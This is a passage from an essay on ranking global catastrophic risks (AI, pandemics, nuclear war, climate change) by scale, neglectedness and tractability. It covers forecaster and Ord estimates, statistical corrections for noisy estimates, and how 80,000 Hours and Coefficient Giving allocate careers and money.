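Counting only donors' money changes the results most:

| Risk | Donors' spending | Catastrophe, low | Catastrophe, high | Extinction, low | Extinction, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1.85 billion | 11.5 | 65 | 2.1 | 16 |
| Pandemics | $1 billion | 18 | 39 | 0.12 | 10 |
| Nuclear war | $50 million | 800 | 1,600 | 15 | 110 |
| Climate change | $8 billion | 0.75 | 3.8 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

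Nuclear war now ranks first on every measure, including extinction. But this table assumes that another $50 million from donors would remove 10% of the risk of nuclear war, which is hard to believe when governments already spend billions on reducing it. If the money removed only 1%, AI would again lead on extinction, by a factor of about 1.4, while nuclear war would still lead on catastrophe.

Donations here may be unusually effective. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* argues that work of the kind these donors paid for helped convince the US government to create New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads. It also says that the MacArthur Foundation provided about 45% of the funding before it left, and that experts have had to look for other careers. A donor could therefore rehire experienced people, which is usually easier than building a field from nothing.

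Climate change comes last in all eight runs. When we count money from all sources, no probability could change that in the catastrophe runs. Climate change gets 160 times as much money as pandemics, so even with the low inputs it would need a 288% chance of causing a catastrophe to match them. In the low extinction run, a 1.9% chance of extinction would be enough, but that is 19 times Ord's figure. The result is less secure when we count only donors' money. A 9% chance of catastrophe would then move climate change out of last place in the low catastrophe run, and Ord's 1 in 1,000 would do the same in the low extinction run. All eight runs leave out the harm that climate change does without causing a global catastrophe, which is probably most of its harm.

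AI ranks above nuclear war on extinction, counting all sources, under both sets of probabilities. It is still barely ahead (1.9 against 1.8) if we use the low figure for AI and the high one for nuclear war. But nuclear war would be slightly ahead if it were much more tractable, for example if doubling the money removed 10% of the risk from nuclear war but only 1% of the risk from AI. Such a difference is possible, because arms control has a track record and nobody knows how to guarantee that a very powerful AI system is safe.

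### How large a gap has to be

Changing one input at a time can understate the uncertainty, because all of the inputs may be wrong at once. Suppose that the errors in scale, tractability and neglectedness are independent, and that each has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three.

On a logarithmic scale, the variances of independent errors add. The total for one cause therefore has a standard deviation of √3 × 0.5 = 0.87 orders of magnitude. The gap between two causes involves six uncertain factors, so its standard deviation is √6 × 0.5 = 1.22. A tenfold gap is one order of magnitude, or 0.82 standard deviations, so under a normal distribution the cause that looks better has a 79% chance of being better.

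| Apparent gap | Points on 80,000 Hours' scale | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 66% |
| 10 times | 2 | 79% |
| 30 times | 3 | 89% |
| 100 times | 4 | 95% |
| 1,000 times | 6 | 99% |

80,000 Hours has a similar rule. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points (a factor of 100) or more, and treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call. The rule is a judgement, but it fits this illustration well.

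In the runs that count all sources, AI leads nuclear war on extinction by a factor of about eight, which gives a 77% chance that this order is right. In the low catastrophe run, nuclear war has a small lead over AI, and the chance that this order is right is only 53%. Pandemics lead climate change by a factor of at least 190, which gives about a 97% chance that this order is right.

These percentages would be lower if the inputs were less certain. In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that each of his estimates could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low, which is about the size of error assumed here. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that this range is surprisingly precise for such a speculative subject, and suggests that some of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 50. If scale is uncertain by an order of magnitude, a tenfold gap correctly ranks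 two causes 72% of the time, and a hundredfold gap does so 88% of the time.

Errors that two causes share have the opposite effect, because they cancel when the causes are compared. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement between forecasters is therefore about how dangerous the world is in general, which doesn't affect the ranking. The superforecasters thought extinction was 5.1 times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. The figures from specialists in each risk give a ratio of 5.5, even though both probabilities are more than seven times higher. If errors in scale were entirely shared, a tenfold gap would be in the right direction 84% of the time.

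Picking the cause with the highest estimate introduces another error. Suppose four causes are equally good, and each estimate has the standard deviation of 0.87 given above. The top-ranked cause will typically look about eight times better than it is, and four times better than the runner-up. With ten causes, it will look about 20 times better than it is. The more causes someone compares, the larger the lead has to be before it is good evidence that the top-ranked cause is better.

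### When one risk causes another

The four rows overlap. Hadshar lists biological and nuclear weapons among the ways the tournament's forecasters thought an AI could cause a catastrophe. If an AI system designed a virus that killed a billion people, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI, another under engineered pandemics, and a third under both. Williams suggests that some biology experts may have given high overall figures because they were thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen, which the tournament's more specific questions did not cover.

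The AI and engineered-pandemic figures could overlap heavily, so adding them might count the same deaths twice. If a quarter of the AI experts' 12% came from engineered pathogens, that would be 3 percentage points, as much as the biology experts' entire figure for engineered pandemics.

AI can also raise the chance of a pandemic without any system escaping control. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps more science graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and plan attacks with them. If the share of graduates able to make such pathogens rose by ten percentage points, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave similar medians, though with high uncertainty.

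Dividing 12,000 deaths by the extra 0.85% gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than a global catastrophe. But suppose that half of the superforecasters' 0.8% for an engineered catastrophe comes from lone attackers, and that this half grows in the same proportion. The total would then rise to about 3.1%. The increase of 2.3 percentage points would be larger than their whole figure for AI. (The 0.8% may already allow for some help from AI, in which case the increase would be smaller.)

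Something similar could happen with nuclear war. If AI made it easier to find submarines, for example, a country that feared losing its missiles might decide to fire first. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists AI that destabilises nuclear strategy among dangers that Ord's figure for "unaligned AI" may or may not cover.

The 2026 expert panel's median forecasts under rapid AI progress were a 10% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe caused directly by AI and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated the share of catastrophic risk that each expert attributed directly to AI. The median share was about 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

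Subtracting 10% from 15% leaves about 5% for everything else. If AI's 2% under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which also leaves about 5%. This calculation is rough because medians need not be consistent with each other. The experts therefore seem to have attributed almost all of the extra danger from rapid progress to AI. Either they expected AI to have little effect on other risks, or they counted a pandemic that AI made possible as an AI catastrophe. Their written reasons suggest that they disagreed about this. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others considered the remaining risks substantial.

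### Adding risks and sharing the credit

Even completely separate risks don't simply add, because more than one of them can happen. Two independent risks of 60% can't make a total of 120%. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

or 84%. For small risks the correction is minor. The specialists' catastrophe figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war add up to 23.9%, and combining them as independent risks gives 22.2%.

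Under the same formula, removing one risk while others remain lowers the total by slightly less than the size of that risk. Removing the 12% risk that the specialists assigned to AI would lower the total from 22.2% to 11.5%, a fall of 10.6 percentage points, because in some futures where AI would have caused a catastrophe, something else would cause one anyway.

When a disaster needs two causes, the estimator also has to decide how to divide the risk between them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from AI without engineered pathogens is 2%, the chance of one from engineered pathogens without AI is 1%, and the chance of one that needs both is 1%. The total is 4%. Making AI safe would reduce the risk by 3 percentage points, and stopping engineered pathogens would reduce it by 2. These reductions add up to 5 points, more than the whole risk, because either measure would prevent the disasters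 that need both causes.

A donor choosing between the two should use the full 3 and 2, since each is what that success would achieve. Splitting the overlap equally gives shares of 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to the total and so might suit a chart, but they would understate the value of both kinds of work.

The donor should not add the full benefits of two programmes that prevent the same disasters, though. Suppose a programme to secure AI models and one to screen orders for synthetic DNA would each halve the 1% risk of a disaster that needs both causes. Whichever comes first removes 0.5 percentage points, and the other removes only 0.25 because half the risk is already gone.

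The climate estimate should also include the risk from any wars that climate change causes. Hilton puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000, so he thinks most of the danger comes from a war's indirect effects. Replying to a critic who described ways climate change could end in catastrophe, he says such scenarios require many unlikely events. If, for illustration, warming accounts for a twentieth of the superforecasters' 4% estimate for nuclear catastrophe, stopping warming would remove another 0.2 percentage points of risk. That would raise the low climate figure from 0.6% to 0.8%, which would not change any of the rankings.

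### The early scores and Ord's estimates

80,000 Hours published scores like these for about ten problems in 2016 and revised its method in 2017. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, AI had the highest score in the 2016 version and was more than 1,000 times as promising as health in developing countries, which had the lowest. That gap of over six points passes the four-point test. But 80,000 Hours didn't believe the real differences were as large as its scores implied, partly because a very high score may be a mistake and partly because work on less pressing problems can prove useful in unexpected ways.

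Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, responded to the list in *Best problems to work on?* with a different order. He ranked nuclear war first among existential risks because it could happen in any year, followed by biotechnology and AI. But he said AI might still come first for research groups like his own, which could help make it less neglected. His rankings for humanity and for his colleagues differed for the same reason that the superforecasters gave different answers about $50 billion and $10,000.

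Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover existential catastrophe over about a century:

| Risk | Ord's estimate | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Specialists, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 33 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 180 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | not asked | not asked |
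| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

He also gave 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for a group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. Because he counted any permanent loss of humanity's potential, his figures should be higher than the forecasters', but that is unlikely to explain a 300-fold difference on engineered pandemics.

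Ord and the superforecasters agree that AI is the largest risk, but disagree most about pandemics and nuclear war. A reader of the tournament's results noted that the superforecasters thought nuclear war was 7.4 times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought the pandemic was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Their ratios differ by a factor of nearly 250. Using Ord's probabilities and counting money from all sources, an extra $10 million a year does about 15 times as much good in AI as in pandemics, and ten times as much in pandemics as in nuclear war.

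*Exaggerating the risks* argues that Ord does not provide enough support for his pandemic estimates, and treats the 1 in 30 as especially high. The seven biology experts gave a figure a third as large as his, which still gives some support for taking the risk seriously. But the group was small, and it was probably more worried than most biologists because the organisers had looked for some experts with an interest in existential risk.

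### What has changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains how each of the four risks had changed about four years after *The Precipice* came out. He thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen. Emissions are well below the worst path that climate scientists had considered, and the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely, but only the lower emissions are an achievement of climate policy. The narrower range means the danger was never as great as people had feared, so that part of the fall is not evidence that climate spending works.

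Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, New START was nearing its end, and he expected arsenals to grow again. When he wrote the book, he knew of no scientific account of how a war with existing arsenals could lead to extinction, which was one reason for his low estimate. Much larger arsenals would weaken that argument.

Some developments reduce pandemic risk, while others increase it. Scientists developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can now reveal an unknown pathogen, and better air filtration or ultraviolet light could slow almost any airborne disease. But Ord was disappointed by how little Britain and the US spent on preparing for the next pandemic, and he expected AI to increase the number of people able to make a pathogen.

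On AI, he took some comfort from the shift to language models. Unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in the book, they learn a great deal about human values from text, and they are agents only if people make them so. He also thought their abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote the text. The last two points are less reassuring now that AI agents have outdone experienced researchers at reducing some alignment failures. He warned, too, that the largest companies in the world had joined the race to build advanced AI.

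80,000 Hours has also changed its list. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added the use of AI to seize power near the top, and the list now covers nuclear weapons under great power conflict. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the nine entries in January, with power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second, engineered pandemics third, great power conflict fifth and climate change ninth.

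Climate change is at the bottom of this list, as in all eight runs above. AI is at the top, which matches three of the four runs that count money from all sources but none of those that count only donors' money. Pandemics rank above nuclear war, as they do with Ord's probabilities but not with the superforecasters'. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI and pandemics as top issues since 2016. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a member of its staff explains that the ranking relies on judgement and that new lists start from previous ones. The agreement between lists is therefore weaker evidence than if each had been made independently.

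## From estimates to decisions about money and careers

The cause with the highest score is probably overrated, because a cause is more likely to rank first if its score is too high. A donor who acts on the raw figures should therefore expect the money to do somewhat less good than estimated.

### Shrinking the winner's lead

The correction is the one used earlier for a single surprising project. As an illustration, suppose the true cost-effectiveness of causes varies with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and each estimate has an error of 0.87 orders of magnitude, as in the comparison of the four risks. The share of an apparent gap that is likely to be real is then

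1² / (1² + 0.87²) = 0.57.

An apparent 10,000-fold advantage is four orders of magnitude. Multiplying four by 0.57 gives about 2.3 orders of magnitude, or about 190-fold. The same adjustment reduces AI's eightfold lead over nuclear war on extinction risk to about 3.3-fold.

80,000 Hours made a similar adjustment informally when it doubted the 10,000-fold gaps that its old scores implied. It now says that extra work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. The 190-fold figure falls inside that range, but only because of how much causes are assumed to differ. The 10,000-fold advantage would shrink to tenfold if causes truly differed by half an order of magnitude, but only to about 2,300-fold if they differed by two orders of magnitude.

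Data on health treatments show both effects. 80,000 Hours describes a comparison in which the best treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. The original analysis contained mistakes that exaggerated the top result. After corrections, the top treatments still ranked highest and were far better than average.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction narrows the gaps between causes without changing their order, but it can change the order when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose cause A looks 100 times better than a typical cause, with an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and cause B looks 10 times better, with an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude. After the correction, A looks about 4 times better than a typical cause and B about 8 times better.

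Those figures are medians, though. A still has about a 5% chance of being at least 100 times better than typical. Averaged over all the possibilities, A is 26 times better than typical and B is 10 times better. A donor would therefore choose B if going by the median, but A if maximising expected value.

### One calculation or several considerations

Writing for GiveWell in 2014, Holden Karnofsky named two ways of making such a choice. In *sequence thinking*, a person builds one model of the decision, uses a best guess for each step and accepts the result. In *cluster thinking*, they consider the decision from several perspectives and limit the weight of any that is very uncertain.

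Suppose a model makes A look 1,000 times better than B, but B has a better track record, more support from experts and quicker feedback, each of which favours B by a factor of three. Multiplying these factors leaves A ahead by a factor of 37. If the donor distrusts the model enough to cap its influence at a factor of ten, B is ahead by a factor of 2.7.

The cap protects the donor from a single wrong input, such as the 0.75% that should have been 25% in Hazem's estimate. It also makes it hard for a new and very important cause to be chosen, because it has no track record and few experts. In 2015, most donors using cluster thinking would have decided against AI safety. Sequence thinking is also easier to criticise, since people can see which step they disagree with, while nobody can check a cap that exists only in the donor's head. A sensible compromise is to use explicit models to find candidate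 causes and then ask, before moving a lot of money, whether anything outside the model counts against them.

80,000 Hours has moved towards cluster thinking. Arden, its website director at the time, said it had stopped publishing numerical scores because they suggested a misleading precision and were not driving its views. She surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, then decided how to combine them, without a vote or formula. One reader suggested combining the rankings with a formal method, as forecasters do, and making separate lists for separate goals. The reader guessed that farmed animals would come first for welfare in the next few decades, pandemics for global catastrophes and AI for extinction. Separate lists would at least show readers how much a ranking depends on the choice of goal.

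### Small chances and attitudes to risk

In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) describes how Rethink Priorities compared work on existential risk with malaria nets and campaigns for hens. In one project, her colleague Laura Duffy counted only effects over the next 120 to 180 years, or about three generations. Duffy varied the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of a possible backfire, and the number of basis points of risk that $1 billion removes if the project works.

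Researchers surveyed on how much existential risk a project would remove typically estimate 0.1 to 10 basis points. Projects that remove less than about 1.5 basis points came out roughly level with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. Projects that remove much more risk came out 10 to 50 times better. Even under the most favourable assumptions, some of them very implausible, existential risk work came out only about 100 times better than nets.

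The possibility that a project will backfire matters a lot. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and that effect has a 55% chance of being good. If a bad effect would be half as large as a good one, the expected reduction in risk is only 6.5% of the headline figure, so a headline reduction of 10 basis points becomes an expected reduction of 0.65.

Campaigns to get hens out of cages did at least as well as existential risk work in every scenario that Rethink Priorities considered plausible. This result depends on its estimates of how intensely hens can feel pleasure and pain compared with humans. With lower estimates, existential risk work was much better in a couple of scenarios.

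Counting the value of the far future can outweigh all of this. Another colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, compared different assumptions about how risk and value change over time. If the danger soon passes and value then grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be with constant risk and constant value. Even if that combination had only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, it would be the main influence on the result.

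Many people are reluctant to let such a small chance decide where their money goes. Clatterbuck reports that models with risk aversion sometimes favour global health work, such as malaria nets, and sometimes support existential risk work more strongly than expected value does. The results differ because people can be cautious about different things.

Suppose $1 million can either save 200 lives from malaria or lower a 3% risk of extinction by one in 20 million. Counting only people alive today, the second option saves 410 lives in expectation. Some donors mainly want to avoid achieving nothing. A simple model of this preference squares the probability of success before multiplying by the benefit, which makes the second option worth almost nothing.

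Other donors mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, and they can apply the same squaring to humanity's 97% chance of survival. The reduction in extinction risk is then worth about 800 lives and the malaria grant about 190, so the extinction grant is about four times as valuable as the malaria grant, up from about twice.

One reason for donors to care about the difference they personally make is that they want their money to help someone, and a near-certainty of failure is a real drawback for them. An objection is that the people at risk have no reason to care which donor saved them. Donors who are instead cautious about the world's worst outcomes avoid that objection, but they can end up passing up a much larger expected benefit.

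A blunter rule is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. This stops anyone from winning an argument by inventing an ever larger payoff. But it gives odd results when many donors split the funding. A thousand grants like the one above would lower the risk by one in 20,000. A foundation that paid for all of them would count that benefit, while a thousand donors who each paid for one would ignore their share of it, even though the money would have the same effect.

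### Dividing money among worldviews

Donors also disagree about whose welfare counts. Open Philanthropy's answer was *worldview diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016). Open Philanthropy considered backing only its best guess, but decided to put significant resources behind each set of values and assumptions it found highly plausible.

The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters even a little may find work on factory farming far more cost-effective than global health, while someone who thinks it doesn't matter at all will find the same work worthless, and further study of farms wouldn't settle their disagreement.

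Coefficient Giving accepts that there is a good case against diversifying. Investors spread their money because they don't know which stock will do best and want to avoid ruin. A philanthropist whose grants fail does not go bankrupt in the same sense, and so can pursue the highest expected impact.

Its main reply is that there may be no common scale for adding up such different values, so "highest expected impact" may have no single meaning. It calls this position controversial. A donor who rejects it and compares the worldviews on one scale can still have reasons to diversify, such as diminishing returns and the ability to change course.

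The career of Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, shows the value of being able to change course. In the organisation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls that he spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Rapid AI progress changed his mind. If the organisation had followed only his early best guess, it would have had to start its AI safety work from nothing, but it had been funding the field since 2015 and already had staff and grantees who could expand.

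### What 80,000 Hours now recommends

80,000 Hours has instead concentrated on AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives its reasons: AGI by 2030 is plausible, few people are working on the risks, and there may be only a short time to influence laws and norms before they settle. 80,000 Hours still ranks other problems but has mostly stopped investigating those with no connection to AI.

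80,000 Hours calls the top three problems on its list (two AI risks and engineered pandemics) "nearly tied", so a reader with much better prospects in pandemic prevention should not switch to AI just because of the ranking. The lower part of the list deserves less trust as time passes, because 80,000 Hours warns that its views on problems unrelated to AI probably won't stay current.

It also names the four beliefs that most influence the ranking: AGI may arrive soon and transform the world, existential and catastrophic risks matter most because of their scale, future generations count, and a problem can be worth working on even when nobody is sure what helps. Without all four, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rank higher. Someone who also thought that only humans matter might put global health first.

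80,000 Hours thinks that even someone who cares only about people alive today could plausibly rank AI and pandemics highest, provided they expect transformative AGI as soon as 2030. The ranking may therefore depend more on when AGI arrives than on how much future generations matter morally. 80,000 Hours says that factory farming or global health might be more promising if AI progress stalled.

So far AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which supports the bet on timing but doesn't show that a career in AI safety achieves much. 80,000 Hours admits that concentrating on AI deprives other causes of a source of research and advice, which makes them more neglected. It set a fairly high threshold for reversing the decision and planned to work out in advance what signs would show that the decision was going wrong.

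### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, and at most about two-fifths of that went to AI safety and biosecurity combined. In March, it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but that giving is now on track to roughly triple.

Funding for global health has grown just as fast. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and called this a one-off surge. Four months later, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced another $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria, which brought the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. The grants themselves take longer to make, and by the end of November only $373 million of GiveWell's recommended grants for 2026 had received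 funding. Global health has also received the largest share of what Tuna and Moskovitz have given over the years, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

Within global health, funders use cost-effectiveness calculations to decide where money goes. A funder's *bar* is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant it is willing to make. If two funders have different bars, moving money to the one with the higher bar does more good with the same money. In July, as its budget grew, Coefficient Giving halved its bar, so it would now spend up to $100 per year of healthy life, or about 4.5 in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's bar was 6, so its last dollar would do about a third more good than Coefficient Giving's. This was one reason to send GiveWell more money.

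There is no such exchange rate between global health and AI. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula and gives each worldview money according to how credible it seems overall. Its leaders disagree about what counts as diversifying. Berger sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modest form of diversification, while Otis Reid, who works on the same portfolio, thinks the funding bar already accounts for those advantages.

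Forecasts about AI affect the health budget too. If AI goes well and makes the world much richer, fewer people will need health aid later. Coefficient Giving sees this as a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner.

### When a group should spread out

Coefficient Giving thinks a smaller donor can reasonably focus on one area. This makes sense because diminishing returns matter little for small donations. If AI safety gets $1.85 billion a year and returns are logarithmic, a $10,000 donation hardly changes the value of the next dollar, while the last dollar of an extra $1 billion would be 35% less useful than the first.

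If the second-best cause is initially 80% as good per dollar as AI safety, a large funder should begin to switch once it has added about $460 million to AI safety, making the field a quarter larger. If the second-best cause is only a tenth as good, the switch should come after almost $17 billion. Diminishing returns therefore justify spreading money between causes that score similarly, but not when one is far ahead. In that case, a funder that still wants to diversify needs the moral argument.

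The whole field's spending matters, not how balanced one donor's giving looks. Society already divides its resources among thousands of problems, so a donor who gives everything to a neglected one may make the world's overall spending more balanced. This argument does not work for Coefficient Giving in AI safety. It supplied about 70% of the money on Manifund's list for 2025, so its own giving largely determines how quickly returns diminish.

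Another reason for a group to spread out is to learn. If one person tries an unexplored field and finds it promising, others can follow, and if it proves hopeless, the group has lost only one person's time. 80,000 Hours aims to steer most of the people it helps towards its top problems, but not all of them towards the top one or two.

### Personal fit and particular projects

A graduate choosing a career has to consider personal fit, which hardly affects what a donor's money achieves. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone may have 100 times the impact in work that suits them better, which is more than enough to reverse most of the rankings here. In the runs that counted money from all sources, pandemics led climate change by a factor of at least 190, or about 20 after correcting for noisy estimates. A climate scientist who would be only a thirtieth as productive in biosecurity would therefore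 do more good by staying in climate work.

People can misjudge their fit as badly as they misjudge causes, especially before they have tried the work. As a mathematics undergraduate, Neel Nanda thought he would suit finance and not academia. According to 80,000 Hours, several internships changed his mind, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI systems work internally. 80,000 Hours picks its successes as examples, but an internship is still a quick way to replace a guess about fit with some evidence.

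Once a donor has narrowed the choice to two or three causes, time is better spent comparing actual proposals than refining the causes' scores on the three factors. AI's corrected lead over nuclear war is about 3.3-fold, while the best health treatments did 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. If projects against catastrophes vary even a fifth as much, an excellent nuclear project would beat a typical AI one. Halstead's advice to estimate the effect of the money directly is therefore right at this stage.

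Some of the best projects don't exist until a funder helps to create them. Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grants required its staff to recruit a founder or build up an organisation first. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Some would have done so anyway. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects a similar shortage of projects in global health, where there may not be enough concrete plans, or people to carry them out, for the money that is coming.

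Studying projects one at a time is slow, and funders who fear that time is short are deliberately reviewing grants less thoroughly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This makes sense for proposals that are clearly worth funding, but it leaves fewer people to notice a mistaken input. A funder who picks the best of 50 proposals should expect to have overrated it, for the same reason as with the best of ten causes, and should lower the estimate of its value before comparing it with malaria nets.
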